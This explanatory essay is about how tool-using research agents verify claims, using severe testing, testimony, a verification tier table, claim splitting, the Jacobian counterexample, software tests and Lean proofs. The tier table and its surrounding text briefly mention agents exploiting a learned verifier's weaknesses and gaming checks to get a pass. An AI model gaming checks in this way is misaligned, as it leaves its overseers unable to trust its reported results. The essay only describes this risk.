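# Which claims a tool-using AI agent can verify and which it must take on trust

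## What verifying a claim means and where trust remains

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search engine, a code interpreter or a database. Several companies offer research agents that take a user's question, search and read for some minutes, and return a report with citations. The claims an agent finds may include a percentage that anyone can recalculate, an official statistic, a trial result, a quotation from a speech, or a company's statement about its own conduct. The agent can test some of these itself but must take others on trust.

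*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. The tools are fairly standard. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, lists web search, search over stored files, connections to outside servers, and a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an agent that plans, searches and reads in rounds, can connect to outside tools, and returns a cited report. OpenAI requires developers to give the model at least one source of data but makes the code interpreter optional, so a research agent may have several ways of finding out what people have written and no way of calculating anything outside the model itself.

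*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides these tools into two kinds. Evidence tools, such as web search, document retrieval and queries to an outside data service, bring in what others have said, and their output is open-ended and noisy. Verification tools, such as calculators, code interpreters, SQL queries on a database and symbolic algebra solvers, compute or execute something and return a determinate result. Most other tools fall in between. The kind of tool also affects an agent's confidence, and search tends to make it overconfident.

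A tool's repeatability does not settle whether the agent has tested a claim. A SQL query on the same database returns the same total every time, but the agent still has to trust whoever entered the rows. A search can also be a good test. For example, an agent can check whether a minister said certain words by finding the official transcript.

### A check has to be able to fail

A check is a procedure whose result depends on whether the claim is true, and not only on who made it. Testimony is a claim that the agent accepts because it comes from a person, a document or another agent. So if a claim is false, a check must have a decent chance of showing it. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for a method that is practically certain to agree with a claim and could hardly have found a flaw in it. Agreement from such a method is no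 evidence for the claim.

Mayo's example is a scandal at Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up for clinical trials between 2007 and 2010. A statistical model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. Its developers, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, had cross-validated the model, which should mean testing it on samples held back from the data used to build it. But according to a student who raised the alarm, the validation included only the samples that fit the model best, and more than half of the original samples disappeared. Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer center, applied the same methods but kept the training and test samples separate, and found that the model predicted no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result, saying they had not used his method. Although the original validation used real data and a recognized statistical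 technique, it did not verify the model, because a worthless model would also have passed.

How much a pass is worth depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the check, s the chance that a true claim passes, and f the chance that a false claim passes. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(true given pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 700 of 1,000 claims are true (p = 0.7), a check with s = 0.95 and f = 0.1 passes 665 true claims and 30 false ones, so 96% of the claims that pass are true. If f is 0.8 instead, the check passes the same 665 true claims but also 240 false ones, and only 73% of the claims that pass are true. The agent learns very little from a pass in the second case, since 70% of the claims were true to begin with. These numbers are illustrative, but a search for pages that repeat a claim may well behave like the second check, because websites copy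 popular errors as readily as facts.

In the extreme case, a check passes every claim, so s and f both equal 1. All 1,000 claims pass, 700 of them are true, and the probability that a claim is true stays at 70%. A pass multiplies the odds of truth by the ratio of s to f, so it changes nothing whenever the two are equal. That ratio is 9.5 for the first check and about 1.2 for the second. Improving s alone does little for a weak check. Even if the second check passed every true claim, a pass would mean only a 74% chance of truth. Failing the first check is also more informative, since it leaves a claim with an 11% chance of being true, compared with 37% after failing the second.

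Mayo would put this somewhat differently, because she separates how probable a claim is from how well anyone has tested it. The formula is compatible with that distinction. If a claim starts with a probability of 0.99 and passes a useless check, its probability stays at 0.99, so it is highly probable even though it is untested.

An agent has to estimate p, s and f, and its estimates may be poor. Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often claims stated at that confidence are true. If a well-calibrated agent states 100 claims with 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be true.

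### Reasons that rest on other people

People have not personally checked most of what they believe. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) opens with a list of Hardwig's own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a faulty carburetor keeps making the car stall. Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

The argument concerns two people. A has done the inquiry and has evidence for a claim. B has not, and may lack the training to do it or even to follow A's reasoning. But B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig holds that B's belief is then rational. To deny it would be to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and would imply that people grow less rational as their culture comes to know more. Nor does refusing to rely on others help.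 Someone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who defers to experts. (Where the experts themselves disagree, Hardwig concedes, a layman who cannot rank them has no method for deciding.)

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. Researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and seems suspicious.

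Hardwig's limits on what a person can check were time, money and ability, and an agent's are somewhat different. It can recompute in seconds a table that most readers would take on faith, but it cannot use a particle accelerator. An agent will therefore check different claims than a person would, and it will still have to take many on trust.

Hardwig says that B's reasons are good but do not count as evidence for the claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who holds the evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) replies that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason is itself evidence for B. On the arithmetic above, Almassi seems to be right. If A is more likely to assert the claim when it is true than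 when it is false, A's assertion should raise B's confidence, just as a pass would. Hardwig's point about chains still holds, and it may be the more useful part of the argument for an agent, since ten web pages that all go back to one press release should count as one source.

Philosophers also disagree about whether B needs any independent grounds for trusting A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys the positions. Reductionists require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Global reductionists require reasons for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. But to confirm what Alice said I may need Bill, to vouch for Bill I may need Carly, and nobody has time to verify enough of history and medicine at first hand. Local reductionists require only reasons for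 trusting this speaker on this occasion. That avoids the regress, but it has trouble explaining why a traveler who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer.

Non-reductionists, including Hardwig, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Critics object that this would justify believing a random blogger. Some philosophers take a middle position, in which the hearer needs only modest reasons for belief but the speaker must in fact be reliable.

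The charge of gullibility applies more strongly to a research agent than to the traveler, because the agent reads many arbitrary websites. Even the friendlier account of trust has limits that affect the agent's work. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the core cases for taking people at their word as easily known matters on which the speaker has little motive to deceive, such as the time or the way to a gas station. A self-serving assertion gives the hearer a special reason to doubt, and a company's account of its own conduct is very different from the core cases.

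### What a pass takes for granted

Checking a claim reduces what an agent takes on trust, but some trust always remains. Suppose an article reports that a country's exports grew 12% in a year. An agent looks up the two annual totals from a statistics office, divides 56 billion by 50 billion in a code interpreter and gets 1.12, which matches the claim. The agent has still trusted the interpreter, which is safe enough, and the office's totals. It has also assumed that the article and the office use the same definitions. The office may count services as exports while the article's figure may cover only goods, or the article's figure may be adjusted for inflation. The agent has verified that the claim is true if the totals are right and the definitions match.

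The estimate of f, the chance that a false claim passes the check, should account for these assumptions. It is practically zero for the division, but it could be large for the claim about exports if the article's author relied on the same faulty table, because the calculation would then reproduce the error exactly.

Stricter checks have gaps too. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows fixed rules. But as Ding and colleagues point out, it cannot check whether the formal statement it has proved faithfully represents the informal claim. A passing software test shows only what the program does on the input it covers. A conclusion can also be wrong even when its citation is genuine. Ding and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray interpretation that cites a real opacity in the image but reaches the wrong diagnosis. Verification therefore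 always depends on certain assumptions, and a reader needs to know what they are.

### From proof assistants to a model's opinion

Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in eight tiers by soundness and resistance to gaming. A check is sound if a pass entails that the claim is true, and it resists gaming if an agent can't pass it without making the claim true. In the notation above, a sound check has an f of zero, and f stays low for a check that resists gaming even when the system under test is optimizing for a pass.

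| Tier | Signal | Example domain | What a pass can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier (proof assistant) | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the informal claim |
| II | Executable tests, scored reasoning steps | Coding agents | Inputs outside the test; a right number from a wrong mechanism |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories, physics | What the measurement means |
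| IV | Grounding in cited sources | Deep research, literature reviews | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
| V | Proxy rewards, learned verifiers | Automated research loops | Whether the agent has exploited the verifier's weaknesses |
| VI | Human expert judgment | Human–AI collaboration | Errors below the surface that the expert sees |
| VII | Agreement between agents, logs | Multi-agent systems | Whether the agents share a bias |
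| VIII | The model's own judgment | Language models as judges | Almost everything |

Tier VII, agreement among several agents after a debate, is weaker than it looks because models with shared training data tend to share blind spots, so their agreement can rise without any rise in correctness. Tier VIII, which uses models as judges, is weaker still because they show a bias toward longer answers and toward their own. Most research by language-model agents nonetheless relies heavily on Tiers IV to VIII, according to Ding and colleagues. Outsiders often lack the material for stronger checks. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

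Some of the placings are debatable. It seems fair to rank an automatic test above a careful human reader, because an agent can mislead a reader more easily than a test. It is less clear why citation grounding should rank above an expert. Deciding whether a source supports a conclusion also takes judgment, and a specialist who reads the source may catch problems that a matching citation does not reveal. Ding and colleagues explain the order as a ranking of how independent each check is from the system under test, and it makes most sense read that way. It is a poor guide to which check will be more accurate on a particular claim.

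The ladder also ranks research domains by the strongest check each one allows, but a single document mixes claims from several tiers. A report on a new drug might contain a price comparison that code can recompute, a quotation from a regulator, a trial result, a sales forecast and the manufacturer's assurance that it warned doctors about side effects. The agent may have no way to check the manufacturer's assurance.

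Ding and colleagues find the same mixture inside individual systems. A theorem-proving pipeline reaches Tier I for the proof, but only Tier V or VIII for translating the informal conjecture into formal language. An astronomy agent reaches Tier III when it decides where to point a telescope, because the follow-up observation confirms or refutes the decision, but Tier VI at best when it interprets a spectrum. They describe a recurring mistake of treating the rest of a system as if it were as credible as its best-checked part. Even if the drug report's arithmetic is correct, for example, it doesn't show whether the manufacturer warned anyone.

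## Splitting a claim into parts and choosing a check for each

Like the drug report, a single sentence can mix claims that need different checks. One sentence in the report might say that the drug costs 18% less than its main rival and that it cut hospital admissions by a third in a 2025 trial. That sentence contains two atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false as a whole and for an agent to check separately.

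The agent first extracts the atomic claims and discards any too vague to test, such as a remark that the drug is "a game changer". For each remaining claim, it works out what it would observe if the claim were false. If the price claim is false, the list prices of the two drugs will give a different percentage. If the trial claim is false, the results table will show a different reduction, or there will be no such trial. The agent then picks a tool that can make that observation. If it has no such tool, it can only accept the claim as testimony or leave it out.

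A model that judges a compound claim in one pass can miss a false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh the evidence against a third, so the model accepts the whole claim. Splitting a claim also shows how much a reader must believe to accept it. If it has four independent parts, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

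### Which statements are specific enough to test

Early systems for scoring the factual accuracy of long texts extracted every claim they could find. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that one of them, SAFE, produced items such as "3.2 is a number" and split a single remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims. The paper's own system leaves out advice, fiction and opinions, and extracts only "verifiable claims", each describing a single event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify it. Human raters preferred the resulting lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments.

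*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a statement verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough information to check it. The paper distinguishes statements that stand alone, such as one giving the memory bandwidth of a particular graphics card, from statements that need context. To test whether the difference in bandwidth between two cards is "relatively small", an agent needs both bandwidths and a standard for what counts as small. The paper's system can also label a claim undecidable, which seems better than forcing a verdict.

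A claim can name everything it refers to and still be too vague to check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that replacing "it" with a name does not specify the quantifier, time interval, population, measure or data revision. "Unemployment in France fell last year" leaves open which age group, which months, and whether the figure is the first release or a later correction. They surveyed 121 works and identified none that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as important only if adding it would change the verdict. If unemployment fell on every measure, the agent does not need to know which one the writer meant.

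These criteria all concern a claim's wording, but an agent also needs the means to test the claim. "The board learned of the defect on March 3" describes a single dated event, but an agent with web search cannot read the board's minutes. The definition in *VeriFastScore* (2025) adds that claims should be verifiable against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. That helps, but it doesn't specify which sources a particular agent can open. It also leaves out calculations that no one has published but a code interpreter could do in a second.

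Search results often fail to settle claims that are verifiable in principle. Song and colleagues gave human annotators 320 claims that their system had extracted as verifiable, each with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and left 42% undecided. In a separate set of examples, one unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. A historian with the right archive might settle that, but none of the search snippets mentioned stuffed tigers together with that period.

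### A worked example: the Jacobian conjecture

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and "fable", Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, for working on it during the World Cup final. An agent that reads "an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture" can test some parts of that claim completely and others hardly at all.

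The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, the Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or squeezes the space nearby. If it isn't zero, the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map. To refute it, someone needs a map that has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same point, because no map can send that point back to both.

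The mathematician Terence Tao writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. It takes three numbers, here x, y and z, to three others:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The claim is that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, every term with an x or a y disappears, leaving F₁ = −1/4 and zeros for the rest. For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

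F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point flips the signs of x and y. That leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, which are zero anyway. So the three points do map to the same place.

To check the determinant, the agent differentiates each of the three formulas by x, y and z, puts the nine results in a 3 × 3 grid, and has a symbolic algebra program expand the determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. A reader can check the case x = 0 by hand, where the derivatives of F₃ are 2, 0 and 0, and the determinant reduces to 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. But checking a few points is weaker than expanding the determinant, since a determinant that varies could still equal −2 at those points. Quantum Calculus's *Jacobian conjecture solution* (2026) gives Mathematica code for the check, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz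 (2026) confirmed the result with a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

| Part of the claim | What would differ if it were false | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Three points go to the same place | Substitution would give different outputs | Arithmetic |
| The determinant is −2 everywhere | Some x, y or z would survive the expansion | Symbolic algebra |
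| The conjecture rules out such a map | Reference works would state it differently | Looking up the definition |
| Fable helped Alpöge find the map | Records of the session would show other work | None from outside; testimony |
| Brute force would hardly have found it | An ordinary search would turn it up cheaply | Expert judgment, partly checkable |

No calculation can show that the map refutes the Jacobian conjecture in particular, because that depends on what mathematicians mean by the name. Tao states the conjecture for complex numbers, while the mathematician John D. Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), states it for real ones. The map is a counterexample to both versions, because its coefficients are whole numbers and the coordinates of the three points are ordinary fractions. Cook notes that the example extends to every dimension above three if the map leaves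 the extra coordinates unchanged. "The Jacobian conjecture is false" is therefore true of the general conjecture, but the original two-dimensional form remains open.

The account of who found the map, and how, rests on testimony. Monash Lens's *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) reported that no details were public about how Alpöge had prompted the model or what it had produced. Ramos and colleagues also mention Fable's role, but they cite Alpöge's announcement for it, so their paper is independent evidence for the mathematics but not for Fable's role. Alpöge was there and knows what happened, which counts for a lot, but also works for the company that sells the model.

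Tao's view that brute force was very unlikely to find the map is an expert judgment based partly on arithmetic. The determinant could have had degree as high as 18, and every coefficient except the constant had to be zero. The post gives 1,299 as the number of those equations, but its formula, C(21, 3) − 1, equals 1,329. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three that make up a map have 360. The error in the post doesn't affect the argument. But the count is weaker evidence about a search limited to maps with some special symmetry, and a reader has to rely on Tao's judgment there.

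Asking a language model may not help an agent check a recent claim. A couple of days after the counterexample was announced, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that the premise was wrong, because no one had found a counterexample, and asked for a source. Cook doesn't name the version or mention a search, and the answer looks like recall from training data older than July. If so, Claude would have given the same answer whether the announcement was true or false, so its denial was no evidence either way. An agent can instead substitute the three points into the formula, which doesn't depend on what a model remembers.

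### Where splitting fails

A claim can be false even when each of its parts is true. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship *solidified* his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. An agent could confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. It has to list that connection as a separate part, and often no tool can test it.

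The order of sentences can imply a claim. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a language model break summaries of books and television episodes into events, then retell the events in a shuffled order as though they had happened that way. In one illustration, Mike's violence came before a breakup and Amy's outing with John, but the altered story makes the outing look like the cause. FactScore, which checks each atomic fact separately, scored 50.45 at telling true summaries from altered ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, which read each text whole, did best at 64.23. Newer models would probably score higher, but a better model would not fix a method that never compares the order of events.

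Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, study what they call compositionally infeasible claims. The evidence supports the most prominent part of such a claim but contradicts a less prominent one. Sometimes the contradiction appears only when a reader combines several passages. For example, a breast cancer trial admitted only Japanese women with tumors larger than 2 cm. The false claim gets the disease and the tumor size right but says women could enroll regardless of geographic or ethnic background.

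All eight commercial models in the study rejected a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false ones. On clinical trials, GPT-5.4 rejected 94.1% of the ordinary false claims and 88.7% of these. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. The researchers then told the Gemini model to list the subclaims and accept a claim only if the evidence supported every one. It rejected more false claims but also more true ones, so it became stricter without getting better at telling them apart. Only one person validated the constructed claims, and some labels may be wrong, but the drop appeared in all three kinds of evidence.

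An agent that splits claims carefully should be able to handle the trial example. If it lists "regardless of ethnic background" as a separate part, it can refute that part from one line of the eligibility criteria. In a harder example, one version of a method has the best score in a table, and the false claim says that all versions consistently do best. The agent has to compare several rows to see that the generalization fails.

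Splitting a claim can also make results worse if the agent doesn't look for separate evidence for each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, divided 399 complex rumors into 1,169 subclaims. Splitting helped significantly when each subclaim came with its own matched passages. When the model received the same block of evidence for every subclaim, splitting didn't improve performance and often lowered it. A wrong verdict on one subclaim can also make the overall verdict wrong, and abstaining on doubtful subclaims did less damage than guessing.

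Other results are mixed too. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but took two to four times as much time and money. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it lowered accuracy on numerical claims, mainly because some subquestions led the model to side issues. It therefore seems sensible for an agent to search separately for each part that matters, then reread the original sentence as a whole.

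### When a check is worth its cost

A long report may contain hundreds of atomic claims, and no agent should spend the same effort on all of them. A simple rule is to check a claim when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here p is the prior probability of truth, as before, and d is the detection rate, 1 − f. L is the loss from letting a false claim through, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent. These figures are illustrative:

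| Situation | p | d | L | Expected saving | c | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important figure, good check | 0.70 | 0.9 | $50 | $13.50 | $1 | Yes |
| Important figure, already well supported | 0.99 | 0.9 | $50 | $0.45 | $1 | No |
| Minor detail, weak check | 0.70 | 0.2 | $15 | $0.90 | $1 | No |
| Well-supported sum, code interpreter | 0.99 | 1.0 | $50 | $0.50 | $0.01 | Yes |

If a check costs $1 and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $50, checking is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than about 98% sure. Calculations that cost little are nearly always worth doing, which is one reason to separate them from the rest of the sentence.

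The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly fails 5% of true claims and dropping a true claim costs $10, false alarms add an expected cost of $0.35 for the important figure in the first row, which hardly matters. For the well-supported figure in the second row, they add about $0.50, slightly more than the saving, so even a free check of that figure would do more harm than good if the agent dropped every claim that failed. It would help to look again at failed claims before dropping them.

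Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to make a simpler version of this decision. EAVer extracts the claims from a text, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same entity. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it runs a focused search for the group and condenses the results into a short memo that it can use to check all the related claims. Sharing a search this way saves money, but the decision to search doesn't depend on how much an error would matter.

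The version built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 3.14 searches per text, compared with 15.62 for the older search-based system that searched least. It was also more accurate, scoring 73.4 and 74.1 on two benchmarks, against 70.6 and 69.3 for the best older system on each, on a scale that weights supported and unsupported claims equally. Removing the confidence rule on the second benchmark nearly doubled the number of searches and lowered the score to 72.2, so skipping those searches apparently did little harm to accuracy.

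EAVer's confidence is only a rough guide, however. Its final verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence ones. The researchers suggest that obscure names lead to precise searches, while familiar topics can lead to broad and confusing ones. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. EAVer also accepted 42% of unsupported claims on one benchmark and 36% on the other, compared with roughly 89% for the same base model without the training or any search. If we treat unsupported claims as false, f is still around 0.4.

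## Calculation, code execution and formal proof

A calculation can be a far stronger check than a search. Suppose an agent reads that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. It can multiply the two numbers, and a false claim of this kind has practically no chance of passing. Finding the factors takes more work, since dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime succeeds only on the 23rd attempt.

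The gap grows with the size of the number. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that internet security depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. Cook also mentions differential equations, where the unknown is a function. Finding the solution y = e^(x²) to y′ = 2xy may take a lucky guess, but a student can check it by differentiating y and confirming that both sides of the equation equal 2xe^(x²).

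### Why checking is often cheaper than finding

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, can require visiting hundreds of websites, but confirming a proposed answer may take only a few searches.

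Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, a person more or less has to add them again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing new code. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei notes that anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can make checking faster. With an answer key, a marker can check a competition problem instantly, and a good set of test cases can similarly speed up checking a program.

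Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, needs a score for every attempt. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

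Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few benchmarks of hard-to-check tasks to compare with. The wave of AI proofs in 2026 is probably better evidence for the law.

A task that was easy to check in training may be hard to check in use. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics. During training, a program compares the model's answer with the official one. Without the official answer, checking a final number is almost as hard as solving the problem. So an agent that is good at a kind of problem can't necessarily verify a particular answer.

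The idea that checking is easier also faces a more general objection. A beginner can write a program that stops, but no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running.

The usual reply is that nobody needs such a checker, because a client can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does. Similarly, a recipient will have great trouble confirming that the product of two huge primes has exactly two prime factors, but can do so easily if the sender includes the primes. How easy a claim is to check therefore depends partly on what its source is willing to supply.

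Sending work back is less effective against someone who is trying to deceive the checker. A programmer who wants to hide a weakness needs only one place to put it, and can make the surrounding code look ordinary. If a reviewer reports that a certain line leaks passwords, others can usually confirm it quickly, but it is much harder to confirm that no line does.

### One case or every case

One example is enough to show that a program has a flaw. No single example can show that it has none, because that claim covers every input. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check because one example is enough to refute a universal claim.

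An agent can sometimes verify a claim about every case by checking them all. To confirm that 8,053 is prime, it needs to divide by only 24 primes, because any factorization would include a prime no larger than the square root, about 89.7. If there are infinitely many cases, checking them one by one can't prove the claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An agent that stopped after the first 40 values would have found no counterexample to the false claim that the formula always gives a prime.

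Claims in ordinary prose are often ambiguous about how many cases they cover. "The model can solve olympiad problems" may mean that it has solved some or that it solves nearly all of them. An agent has to decide which is meant before it can tell whether a single success is enough to confirm the claim.

### What a passing test establishes

A software test compares a program's output on some input with the expected answer. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected answer for that input. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers often take a random sample.

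Suppose the program fails on a fraction q of inputs, and the agent draws n of them independently at random. Each has a probability of 1 − q of passing, so

P(all n pass) = (1 − q)ⁿ

The agent wants to know how large q could be before a clean run would be surprising, say less than 5% likely. Setting the right side to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so

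q ≈ 3/n

If a program passes 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, at about 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049, so a program that failed 1% of the time would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes with no failures.

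The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, a program that calculates people's ages might crash for anyone born on February 29. If all dates of birth are equally likely, that is one person in 1,461, and a random sample of 300 will include nobody with that birthday about 81% of the time. The failure rate is only 0.07%, so the bound from the rule of three is correct. But the program fails every time for people born on that day, and an attacker who knows about the bug can enter February 29 as often as they like.

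Tests can also miss what the user wanted. According to *Rethinking Verifiability*, tests that an agent has to infer from written instructions are a weaker form of verification than tests supplied with the task. Suppose a hospital asks for the average wait among patients who saw a doctor, and the agent's code also counts those who left before seeing one. A test with three invented patients who all saw a doctor will pass, and so will a test with more random patients of the same kind. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same misreading of the request.

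Code written to check a claim can repeat the claim's mistake. Say a company's sales rose 50% one year and fell 30% the next, and an article reports average growth of 10% a year. An agent writes a program that adds 50 and −30, divides by two, and gets 10, so it accepts the claim. But sales of 100 would have risen to 150 and then fallen to 105, which is growth of only about 2.5% a year. The interpreter did the arithmetic correctly, but the agent's program used the same wrong method as the article.

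In the notation used earlier, f is close to 1 for any error that the agent shares with its source. A careless test may not reveal the error either. For example, if growth is 10% in both years, the right and wrong methods both give 10%. Calculating the result by a different route, such as from the sales totals at the start and end, would be a better check. Rerunning a study's original code can't provide this independence. Since reading code can take as long as writing it, an agent may do well to write its own version before looking at the source's method.

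### What a proof assistant leaves to the reader

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks the steps, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the proof, which may be very long. When an OpenAI model settled a question by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, mainly because it needed a deep earlier result that nobody had formalized.

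It remains to check that the formal statement matches the prose, and subtraction is an easy place to go wrong. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b + b is never smaller than b. In ordinary arithmetic this is false, since 3 − 5 + 5 is 3, which is smaller than 5. The proof is valid, but anyone who translated the formal statement into everyday language without knowing the convention would get a false claim that appeared to be proved.

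A statement can also be true merely because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is easy to prove because there are no such primes. If a formal definition accidentally excludes every object the author had in mind, theorems about "all" of those objects are worthless in the same way.

The inspection also covers the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. An author could add another that assumes the hard part of the theorem, or use the placeholder "sorry" to leave a step unproved for now. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, including the one that "sorry" introduces, so checking them is quick.

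Projects that use Lean tend to leave proofs to software and have people check the statements. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful. On the Lean project's leaderboard for AI systems, new problems are reviewed before they are accepted, and software verifies the solutions. For the benchmark in *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited 341 target statements and left the proofs to the agents.

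Checking the translation still takes much less reading than checking all the mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release with 249 pages of mathematics. An accompanying file listed the 12 main formal statements, with the location and axioms of each, so someone checking the translation into Lean could read those instead. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so the translation had passed a much weaker check than the proofs.

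### Reading the scope of the 9/4 proof

In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two n × n matrices, or square grids of numbers, grows with n. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, which has an exponent of 3, and by about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result and what the Lean version covers.

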